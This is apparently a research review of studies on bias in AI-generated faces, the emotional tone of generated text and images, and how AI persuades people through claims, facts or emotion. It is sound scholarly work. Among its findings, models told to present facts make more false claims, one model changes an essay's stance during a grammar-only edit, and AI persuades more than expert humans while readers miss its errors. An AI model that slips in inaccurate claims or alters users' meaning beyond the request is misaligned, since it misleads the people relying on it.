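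This is strong evidence against a simple bias in the programs, but it does not rule out a subtler one. A program might respond more strongly to smooth skin or flattering light on a white face than on a Black one, and the comparison would not detect that. The zero in the last row is also hard to interpret because the same program supplied both the attractiveness score and most of the features used in the adjustment.

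Skin tone alone does not explain the gap, because most of it remained under the two main programs after adjustment for skin lightness. The generators seem to make faces labeled "Black" or "Nigerian" less flattering in other ways too. However, these tests all rely on programs whose scores agree only moderately with human ratings. The researchers had required a correlation of at least 0.50 for their primary program, but it reached only 0.48. All the human raters lived in the United States, so people elsewhere might rank the faces differently.

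### The hiring experiment

Alvero and colleagues next tested whether very attractive generated faces change how people treat real job candidates. They recruited 570 US adults to assess applicants for a customer-service job. Everyone first rated the same four candidates so that the researchers could adjust for strict and lenient raters. Each person then rated 20 more profiles. Twelve showed everyone the same real candidates. The other eight had ordinary photographs, retouched versions of those photographs or generated faces, depending on the participant's randomly assigned group. The written qualifications were the same in every group.

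The results below are for the twelve real candidates whom everybody saw. Participants rated hireability and trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

| Other faces seen | Advanced to interview | Hireability | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 77.4% | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% | 5.26 | 5.23 |
| Generated faces | 72.5% | 5.07 | 5.00 |

Seeing the generated faces led viewers to advance fewer real candidates, about 8.7 out of 12 instead of 9.3. After adjustment, it also lowered their ratings of those candidates by 0.15 points for hireability and 0.17 for trustworthiness. Retouching had no such effect. The candidates with generated faces were rated slightly more hireable and trustworthy, but they did not advance significantly more often.

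One possible explanation is a contrast effect, in which the real candidates looked worse beside the generated faces. Alvero and colleagues cite older experiments in which people rated an average face as less attractive after seeing very attractive ones. But the effect did not grow as participants saw more generated faces, and it was no stronger for a candidate shown directly after one.

The experiment cannot show whether beauty or artificiality caused the effect, because no group saw real people as attractive as the generated faces. The researchers picked eight generated faces that earlier raters had scored at 5.75 on average, against 2.99 for the ordinary photographs. The retouching only smoothed and brightened the skin, which raised one program's score by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The generated faces also differed from the photographs in racial and national mix, and people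 in the earlier rating study had recognised these eight as AI-generated 79% of the time.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The results for advancement (p = 0.037) and hireability (p = 0.042) only just pass the customary 5% threshold. The result for trustworthiness was stronger (p = 0.007). The model the researchers had planned to use for advancement did not give a stable result, so they had to substitute another. The experiment covered only one job and one session. The selected faces were also more attractive than the average output of any generator in the rating study, so ordinary generated pictures would probably have a smaller effect.

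### Changes in what viewers believe

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments that tested stereotypes, or beliefs about groups, more directly than the hiring experiment, which measured judgements of individual people. Participants estimated a percentage, such as the share of US accountants who are men. Some first saw six generated faces that all fitted the stereotype, others first saw a varied set of six, and a separate group saw no pictures.

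Stereotyped pictures shifted estimates towards the stereotype in three of the four experiments. For example, people who saw only men gave higher estimates of the share of men in the profession, and people who saw only bearded Middle Eastern men gave higher estimates of the share of Middle Eastern men with beards. In the fourth experiment, stereotyped pictures had no significant effect on estimates of the share of white people in a profession. Varied pictures lowered the estimates in all four experiments.

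Participants' stated beliefs changed, but they gave their estimates right after looking at the pictures. Someone who has just seen six men may treat the pictures as a hint when guessing how many accountants are men. A lower estimate is also not necessarily more accurate, because an evenly split set of pictures could push people below the true figure for a profession that is mostly male.

Telling participants that an artist, not AI, had produced the pictures made no significant difference. The experiment found no sign that pictures are more influential when people think AI made them, although that might be expected from preliminary findings, reported by bidt, that people consider AI fairer than human creators.

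In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people photographs of six real individuals, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants did this 100 times, then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and then repeated the task. White men made up 85% of the people in the generated pictures.

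Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing those pictures and 38.2% afterwards, a rise of 5.8 percentage points. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the figure fell by 1.1 points. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task replicated the findings. The researchers measured the shift soon after exposure, as AlDahoul and colleagues did.

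The same paper also shows how an effect might grow with repetition, though it tested this with an algorithm's labels, not generated pictures. People first judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall. Half the sets were sad, but people called 53% of all the sets sad. An image classifier trained on those answers labelled 65% of new sets sad. A new group of people then saw the classifier's label after each of their own answers, and their answers gradually moved towards the classifier's. They called 51% of sets sad in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. Seeing other people's answers did not have this effect.

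The classifier exaggerated the imbalance because the human answers were inconsistent. When an answer is hard to predict, guessing the slightly more common one reduces errors. In an extreme test, Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", and it labelled every set "sad". Viewers of generated pictures do not usually get a response to each of their judgements, so they may learn more slowly than these participants.

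*Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* describes five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. Participants made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available pictures were stereotypical, but awareness of the problem alone did not stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless.

The best evidence on how long such effects last comes from ordinary pictures found through Google. In an experiment for *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues assigned 423 US participants to search for pictures of occupations, written descriptions of them, or unrelated things such as apples. After each search, participants rated the gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male. Those who searched for pictures gave ratings that were on average 0.06 further from neutral than those of either other group, which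 would be 3 percentage points if the scale stood for the share of men in a job. The difference was much larger for some jobs. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 after reading descriptions and −0.62 after looking at pictures.

Guilbeault and colleagues also gave participants a timed sorting task, which measured how much faster they linked men with science and women with the liberal arts than the reverse. The picture group showed a stronger association than the group that had searched for unrelated things, and the difference was still significant three days later. The researchers call these results only suggestive because psychologists dispute how reliable such tasks are, and because scores were less stable across the team's studies than the stated ratings were. In the first test, the picture group did not differ significantly from the text group. The three-day result comes only from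 the timed task, so it does not show that the change in participants' stated beliefs lasted as long.

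## The emotional tone of generated text and pictures

The emotion named in a prompt can change who appears in the picture. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) examined 56,000 faces generated by eight image models, four Western and four Chinese. Compared with neutral prompts, prompts for negative emotions such as sadness and fear shifted the output towards white, middle-aged, male-looking faces.

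Generated output can also have an emotional tone that nobody requested. Some studies find too much cheerfulness and others too much fear, partly because they measure tone in different ways.

### Word lists, classifiers and human ratings

The simplest way to measure a text's emotional tone is to count words. The NRC (National Research Council of Canada) Emotion Lexicon links English words to eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and to positive or negative feeling. Software looks up each word in a text and reports the share of words in each category. Another tool, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), sorts words into more than 90 categories and gives summary scores, including one for overall tone.

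Counting positive and negative words can give the wrong tone for a sentence such as "The fire killed nobody." If "fire" and "killed" are listed as negative, half the words are negative, although the sentence is good news. Such errors don't necessarily cancel out over many texts. Essays about road safety, for example, have to mention crashes whatever their position.

Classifiers can judge a whole sentence, so they are more likely to interpret "killed nobody" correctly. Some are trained on labelled examples, and others are general language models that follow written instructions. Their results depend on the model and the instructions. In *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), GPT-4o mini rated 53.2% of science news articles as positive when the prompt defined the categories and 61.3% when it did not. An older model, Llama 3 8B, rated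 72.0% as positive. The share of negative articles hardly differed, at 20.3% for GPT-4o mini with definitions and 19.6% for Llama.

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) suggests that annotators, human or machine, are more likely to agree on whether a text is positive or negative than on how strongly. When the same tool scores two sets of texts, the finding that one is more positive is therefore more trustworthy than the exact size of the gap.

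Human ratings come closest to what readers perceive, although readers often disagree. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people rated replies to 101 Reddit posts that asked for support. They rated replies from three language models about 0.4 standard deviations more empathic than replies from people with a background in psychology. A reply can seem empathic without using any emotional words, so counting those words might miss this difference.

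### Student essays revised by people and by models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses word counts to compare human and AI editing. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers later gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared each model's revision with the student's.

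The students' revisions typically changed the share of words in each NRC emotion category by less than 5%. When the models revised the essays, positive wording rose by 37% to 54%, negative wording by 24% to 38%, and wording linked to trust by 17% to 53%. These are relative increases, so an essay with 4 positive words per 100 would end up with about 5.5 to 6.2. The paper's introduction describes emotional language as "roughly doubling", which is more than these figures show. The changes were larger when the models did not receive the expert's comments.

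Even a request to revise grammar could make an essay more favourable to self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks of the cars did not outweigh the cons. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to revise the essay for grammar, it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The revised essay still concluded that America was not ready for the cars, which no longer followed from its argument.

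The word counts don't prove that readers would find the revised essays more emotional. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. Words such as "I" and "it" carry no emotion, so replacing them with adjectives tends to raise both the positive and the negative count. An optimistic argument on this subject can also add negative words. In one paragraph, GPT-5 mini mentioned a fatal collision, crashes and risks while arguing that the benefits were greater.

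### Stronger feeling and weaker positions

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use as they liked. Twenty-seven of the 55 used it heavily, and the other 28 generated little or none of their text with it. GPT-4o then classified each essay's position as for, against or neutral.

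The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. For example, if 30% of the essays by people without AI were neutral, about 51% of those by heavy users would be.

Participants chose how much to use the model, so this comparison is not randomised. People without a firm opinion may have relied on it more and might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem. Still, heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays but said they were less creative and less in their own voice, which suggests that the model did change what they wrote.

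Text can become more emotional while taking a weaker stance. Its emotional wording depends roughly on the sum of positive and negative words, while its lean to one side depends more on the difference between them. "Money can bring joy and security, but chasing it can bring envy and despair" has several emotional words and takes no side, while "Money makes people happier" has only one and takes a clear position. A model that makes a vivid case for each side will use more positive and negative words without reaching a conclusion.

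Abdulhai and colleagues found the extra emotional wording in revised essays about cars, and the neutrality in new essays about money, which were written with a different model. The revised essays moved towards supporting the technology rather than becoming neutral. A model may therefore affect a writer's position differently when it edits a finished argument than when it helps to write a new one.

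### Positive answers and positive news

Other comparisons find that generated text is too positive when the subject calls for negative feeling. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) compared English texts written by humans and by AI to express particular emotions. Human texts expressing anger, fear and sadness scored near zero on LIWC's tone measure, where low scores mean negative feeling, but those by GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored unexpectedly high.

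Generated text also seems to vary less in tone. *DSIPA* (2026) describes a method for detecting AI-written text, in which a language model rewrites a passage in an unemotional style and software measures how much the sentiment changes. Human writing changed more than generated writing, especially in emotional contexts. The generated passages may have had less emotion to remove.

In news writing, the difference in tone between AI models and journalists is small. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) tested how GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek-V3.2 imitate the style of news outlets. The models' articles were 0.07 to 0.18 standard deviations more positive than the journalists' articles, and their sentiment varied less within each topic. They also contained fewer names and numbers, by 0.33 to 0.49 standard deviations, which a reader would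 be more likely to notice than the more positive tone.

AI-written news has become more common. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) reports that detection software flagged more articles in 2023–2024 than in 2020–2022, especially in local news and newspapers. Journalists may edit a model's draft before publishing it, so these articles may be less positive than the ones in the imitation experiment.

A similar lean appears in peer reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues examined 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, each with one review that detection software classed as human and one it classed as AI-generated. On a scale from 0 to 10, the reviews classed as human gave an average score of 4.13, and those classed as AI-generated gave 4.43.

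### Fear in generated pictures

Image models may have the opposite problem. *Generating Fearful Images* (Mehta and Buntain, 2024) compared the emotion in a prompt with the emotion that the resulting picture evokes. The study started with 10,000 prompts that users had given to Stable Diffusion and the resulting pictures. One classifier identified emotions in the prompts, and another identified the main emotion in each picture. The study then grouped the results into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

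Pictures evoked fear about 60% of the time when the prompt expressed fear and nearly 40% of the time when it did not. Both rates were higher than those for any other emotion. For anger, disgust, sadness and surprise, the rate when the prompt did not express the emotion was below 10%.

Fearful prompts are probably much rarer than other prompts, so the rate at which other prompts produce fearful pictures matters more. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts express fear. At rates of 60% for fearful prompts and 40% for the rest, 60 fearful prompts and 360 others would produce a fearful picture. About six in seven fearful pictures would then come from prompts that did not express fear.

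In a later revision of the paper, Mehta and Buntain added two newer models. They sent 3,000 of the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, which produced 1,642 pictures. Most failures seem to have come from moderation rules, often because a prompt named a real person. Mehta and Buntain then gave the 1,642 successful prompts to Stable Diffusion XL. Fear again had the highest rates for both models, followed by joy.

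All these results depend on automated emotion recognition. The picture classifier assigned every picture an emotion because it had no neutral category, while the text classifier could rate a prompt as having little emotion. This difference alone would create mismatches, but it does not explain why so many involved fear. Some checks suggest that the picture classifier is not simply biased towards fear. On a separate set of photographs labelled by people, it wrongly assigned each emotion less than 20% of the time on average, and on images of random noise it tended to assign joy. The researchers also accepted 86% of its labels in a sample of 200.

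Prompts may cause a more serious problem because they usually describe things, not feelings. "A dragon over a castle at night" contains no word for fear, but a faithful picture could be frightening. Mehta and Buntain's method would count that fear as added by the model. People would need to rate both the prompts and the pictures to show how often this happens.

### Missing sadness and anger in faces

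Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe their results in *Position* as the opposite of Mehta and Buntain's. They studied reward models, which score pictures during preference tuning, because these models often give higher scores to conventionally attractive images. One of them, HPSv3, gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical attractive AI-generated pictures score about 10 to 15.

To isolate emotion, one experiment paired generated pictures of happy people with copies edited to make the same people look angry, fearful or sad. A reward model then scored both versions against a prompt describing the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the correct picture higher only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, when random choices would be right half the time. BLIP, an image-and-text model without preference training, was right 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. HPSv3 therefore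 seems to favor happy faces even when the prompt asks for a different emotion.

Guo and colleagues also tested image generators with 30 neutral prompts, inserting one of four emotions into each. They used BLIP to score how well each face showed the requested emotion.

| Model | Happy | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
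| Flux Krea | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Nano Banana | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The first two rows are the most informative because DanceFlux is a version of Flux Dev with further preference tuning. The tuning improved happy faces and made the other three worse. It used an earlier reward model from the HPSv2 series, so HPSv3's much stronger preference for happy faces cannot explain DanceFlux's failures. HPSv2 was right 64% to 88% of the time in the test with edited pictures. Google's Nano Banana did well on negative emotions, so the problem does not affect every commercial system.

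Both papers could be right, because Mehta and Buntain measured what a whole picture makes a viewer feel, while Guo and colleagues measured what a face expresses after a direct request. A model could make ordinary scenes look threatening and still draw a smiling child when someone asks for a frightened one.

An earlier study with human ratings fits the results on faces better. *RePrompt* (Wang, Shen and Lim, 2023) evaluated, with 197 people, software that rewrites prompts to help image models express emotion. The rewriting helped most with negative emotions, which suggests that the original prompts often failed to convey them. But neither this study nor the one by Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison between everyday prompts and pictures, so the evidence for excess fear still comes only from automated classifiers.

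### Which causes researchers have tested

Mehta and Buntain suspect that frightening images are too common in the training data because people respond strongly to negative material online, but they did not examine the training images. By contrast, Taylor and colleagues warned that LAION's aesthetic filter may have removed frightening and sad pictures from Stable Diffusion's training data.

Visual conventions could also make pictures frightening. If many training pictures of castles are dark fantasy paintings, a model may draw any castle under a stormy sky, even if frightening subjects are not especially common in the data. None of these studies trained the same generator on two collections that differ only in emotional balance, which would help to test the first explanation, or only in visual style, which would test the second.

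There is evidence that language models learn about emotion during pre-training. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. Strengthening some of these patterns changed the model's behaviour. The patterns came from pre-training, and post-training changed when they became active. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) also concludes that models acquire the emotional signal in pre-training and that later training reorganises it. This may explain how models can write emotionally, but not why their writing is often too positive.

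Preference tuning is a plausible reason for the positive tone, because the people ranking answers may favour warmth. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) attributes GPT-4's tendency to soften bad news to this process. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training for approval could also encourage emotional and analytical language together, because both help to convince readers. Neither paper compared a model before and after tuning to test its explanation.

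Training can make a model warmer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used answers rewritten to add reassurance, caring language and informality while keeping the same facts. The training also reduced reliability. Because it was designed to add warmth, it does not show how much warmth ordinary preference tuning adds.

Post-training Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the activity of its internal patterns for "gloomy" and "reflective" and reduced that of patterns for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compared how clearly the internal patterns of base models and their tuned versions distinguished emotions during text generation. Tuning had a strong effect on Llama 3.2, a weak one on Llama 3.1 and none on Mistral. These studies measured activity inside models, which may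 not match the tone of the finished text.

The comparison of Flux Dev with DanceFlux is the most direct causal test, but it involves only one pair of image models. The effect of tuning on tone probably depends on what the developer rewards.

### Pictures and videos that attract attention

People who publish pictures online also have a reason to choose emotional ones. Mehta and Buntain cite research showing that pictures and emotional content, especially negative content, increase engagement. They fear a cycle in which frightening pictures attract attention, spread online and enter the training data for the next generation of image models. Such a cycle could reward emotional engagement bait, posts that use emotion mainly to collect likes and shares.

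Evidence from misleading posts on X does not show that AI content is especially negative. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that users had flagged as misleading through the site's Community Notes. The notes identified AI-generated content in 6,024 posts, most of which contained pictures or videos. A language model, Gemma 3, labelled the posts' tone, topic and believability.

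| Feature of the post | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tone | 60.6% | 72.3% |
| Neutral tone | 27.1% | 17.7% |
| Positive tone | 12.4% | 10.1% |
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |

Drolsbach and colleagues describe the AI-generated posts as more positive, but most of the difference is that fewer were negative and more were neutral. Many of the AI-generated posts may have been jokes or spectacles that few people would take literally.

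After adjusting for tone, topic, media type, account size and other features, the researchers found that the AI-generated posts still received 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more views. Tone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage. Negative posts of all kinds received 26.5% more reposts than neutral ones but about 10% fewer views.

This sample cannot show how emotional AI-generated engagement bait is in general. It includes only misleading posts that had a note other users rated as helpful, so it leaves out accurate posts and harmless fiction. Gemma 3 also judged videos from still frames, so its judgments did not account for sounds such as a frightened voice or sad music.

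## Whether emotional wording makes generated text more persuasive

Language models can add appeals to fear, pity or outrage to an argument in seconds. Some researchers worry that such appeals are especially dangerous because strong feelings may keep readers from noticing bad reasoning. Others think generated text persuades mainly because it contains more claims than a person could write in the same time.

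The two views partly concern different outcomes. A text can attract attention, make readers feel something, hide an error, change an opinion or lead to an action, and doing one doesn't guarantee doing another. In experiments on political opinions, telling a model to supply facts worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Facts lose this advantage when the goal is to make people act. Emotional framing may also make errors harder to spot.

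### Spotting a bad argument

A logical fallacy is a flaw in reasoning. One type, ad populum, treats popularity as proof, as in the argument that ferrets must be good pets because more people now keep them. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested whether emotional framing hides such flaws. They took 200 short arguments from a collection of teaching examples, 40 for each of five fallacies. Four language models then wrote 800 emotional versions. Some added a personal story, and others added a vivid scene, such as the joy of watching ferrets play. The rest used loaded words, such as "hate" in place of "don't like".

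Three people judged each argument. All the judges were native English speakers in Britain or the United States who had completed some higher education. They reported the emotion they felt most strongly, chose one of the five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

The judges called about 91% of the original arguments fallacious and about 86% of the emotional versions. They were also worse at naming the fallacy in the emotional versions, where their F1 score fell 14.5%, from 0.56 to about 0.48 out of 1.

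Yet the emotional versions were rated only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average, and 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible. Loaded words reduced the F1 score to 0.47 but made the arguments slightly less convincing than the originals. Readers can apparently reject an argument without identifying what is wrong with it.

The judges often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0.01 to 0.59 for fallacies and from about 0 to 0.14 for emotions. The majority's answer means little where kappa was near the bottom of those ranges.

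The experiment also can't separate the effect of emotion from the effect of rewriting, because nobody judged versions that a model had reworded without adding emotion. Rewriting can remove a fallacy by accident. In an earlier check of eight models, 89% of the rewritten arguments kept the original flaw. Chen and colleagues then chose models and techniques that did well on that check, but if 5% of the final versions had lost their fallacy, that alone could explain the fall from 91% to 86%. Since the collection contained no sound arguments, the results also don't show whether emotion makes people worse at telling good reasoning from bad or just less willing to call an argument fallacious.

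The judges reported feeling an emotion for only about half of the arguments, and it was often not the intended one. Their F1 score for spotting flaws in the arguments was 0.28 when they felt fear, 0.34 when they felt sadness, 0.44 when they felt nothing and 0.53 when they felt enjoyment. Arguments that aroused fear, sadness or enjoyment also seemed more convincing to them than the rest. These results fit the worry about frightening appeals, but the cause could run the other way, because someone who misses the flaw in an alarming argument has more reason to be afraid.

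### Judging which argument is better

A more direct way to test emotional wording is to change it while keeping an argument's content the same. For *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German. The arguments in each pair took the same side on the same subject, but one was more emotional. GPT-4o rewrote that one in calmer language and the other in more emotional language. In a sample of 50 rewrites, people rated the content's similarity to the originals at 4.5 out of 5 on average.

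Five people compared the two arguments in each original pair and in three altered versions of it. The researchers counted emotion as having helped if these people found the emotional argument more convincing at first, but not after GPT-4o made it calmer. They counted emotion as having hurt if the emotional argument lost at first but won or tied after the rewrite.

Emotional wording did not change between 54% and 62% of judgements, depending on where the arguments came from. In British and German parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. In arguments from an online portal, it helped and hurt about equally often. In a German collection on health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that many of the topics in that collection call for factual evidence.

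Emotion can affect how convincing an argument is without changing the judgement of which argument is better. If one argument is much better than the other, it can become less convincing and still be judged the better one.

The method of counting may also create differences between the collections. When the emotional argument starts ahead, any change of mind counts as emotion helping, and when it starts behind, any change counts as emotion hurting. People sometimes answer similar questions inconsistently. If they do so at random, emotion will seem to help in a collection where the emotional arguments were already better, and to hurt in one where they were worse. The results are therefore better evidence that emotional wording often makes no difference than that it helps in parliament and hurts elsewhere.

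### Changing opinions with facts or stories

An argument can seem convincing without changing anyone's opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments that measured changes in opinion. They involved 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

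The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. Five others were to present facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, point out that similar people agree, or use techniques from parliamentary debates. Another was to use deep canvassing, which means drawing out the person's views before arguing. The last let the model choose among these methods.

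Instructing the model to present facts worked best. This moved opinions by 10.6 points compared with the control group, while a basic instruction that specified no particular method moved them by 8.3. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

GPT-4o also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more of these claims changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the instructions was 0.76, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Across all the conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion.

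These results don't show that emotion is ineffective. None of the eight instructions asked for emotional language as such, although storytelling and moral appeals come close. Factual claims can also be emotional. "One in three children here goes to bed hungry" can be checked, but it also appeals to pity. The researchers also randomised the instructions rather than the claims, so a model told to present facts may also have written longer or more confident answers.

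People's own impressions suggest a different ranking. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants debated with a language model and judged whether its messages were persuasive. Personal stories rated highest, at 50%. But these ratings show whether people found a message persuasive, while the *Science* experiments measured whether people changed their minds.

### More claims and more false ones

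Instructing some models to present facts made them less accurate. A second language model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). It judged 81% of the claims accurate overall. The table shows how this share changed for the most persuasive models.

| Model | Told to present facts | Given another instruction |
|---|---|---|
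| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

False claims do not seem to be the reason these models persuaded people. A version of Llama 3.1 that was told to use made-up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because a model producing as much evidence as possible runs out of good evidence and continues with worse evidence.

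In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between the share of false claims in a conversation and whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Readers can therefore miss errors in a long list of plausible claims, even without any emotional framing.

### Changing the format but keeping the claims

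If persuasion depends mainly on the number of claims, presenting the same claims in a different format should make little difference. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a test of this by Lisa Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University. Nearly 3,700 American adults encountered arguments against their own views on immigration or school curricula. One group read a general message, and another read a message tailored to their age, politics and other details. Two more groups chatted with a model, which debated one group and asked the other questions meant to help them persuade themselves. The researchers checked that the core claims were the same in every group.

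Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing side. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations were more persuasive than the general message.

This seems to conflict with the *Science* experiments, in which conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The number of claims could explain the difference, since a nine-minute conversation can include many more than a short message, whereas Argyle's team kept the core claims the same. Argyle's experiments were also much smaller and could have missed a modest advantage for conversation.

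Argyle's team did not vary emotional tone, so their result is only indirect evidence that the claims matter. A better test would give two groups the same claims, one in calm language and the other in emotional language, and then measure their opinions. Chen and Eger kept the content constant but asked only which argument was more convincing.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The number of claims also helps explain why AI now persuades people better than human experts do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared several AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers from a fundraising company in text conversations on British political issues. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

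AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI at full speed.

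Slower, shorter replies supplied fewer facts, and participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Participants also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 to 7 points, so some of AI's advantage could come from rapport.

The human persuaders reported relying more on emotional or personal methods (stories, the other person's values or careful listening) than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. However, the persuaders chose their own methods, and some may have turned to stories because facts were not working.

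### Signing petitions

Persuading people to act may require different methods from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, using real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. In two experiments, 14,779 adults in Britain chatted with a language model for about seven minutes and could then sign a petition with their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

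The second experiment included an explicitly emotional strategy, in which the model was instructed to arouse empathy and moral outrage by using vivid images, asking participants to imagine another person's situation, and presenting the issue as an injustice. Participants' ratings suggest that the strategies generally produced the intended reactions, so the emotional one probably did arouse emotion.

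Presenting facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions of the petitions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Emotional appeals raised it by more than that, but by less than the 20.6 points gained by asking people for increasingly specific commitments. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the methods raised it by 23.7.

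The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among existing supporters. They probably don't need more facts about child poverty, but may need a reason to sign right away.

The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, r was 0.05, and across the eight strategies in the second it was 0.18. These samples are too small to rule out a relationship. With 15 points, a true correlation of about 0.5 would be compatible with the result. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, which leaves little variation to explain.

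### Giving money

AI's advantage over human persuaders extends from changing opinions to raising donations. In the last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

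The researchers had told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. So information can change behaviour, at least when it concerns the results of the action rather than the issue in general. Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers for arousing emotion, but they rated it higher on all seven mechanisms in the survey, which may just reflect a general feeling of having been persuaded. No group talked to a version of Claude that relied on emotional appeals, so the experiment can't show whether facts or emotional appeals raise more money.

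Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When the researchers offered the donors another £1 after about four and a half months, they found no remaining effect on giving.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared short written appeals rather than conversations. About 650 Americans in each of two experiments read six social media posts for cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts. People with academic training in behavioural science wrote the other half in the first experiment, and members of the public wrote it in the second, with a $10 prize for each of the ten best fundraisers.

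| Writers compared with GPT-4.5 | Share of bonus per human post | Share of bonus per GPT-4.5 post |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural scientists | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| Members of the public | 10.5% | 13.3% |

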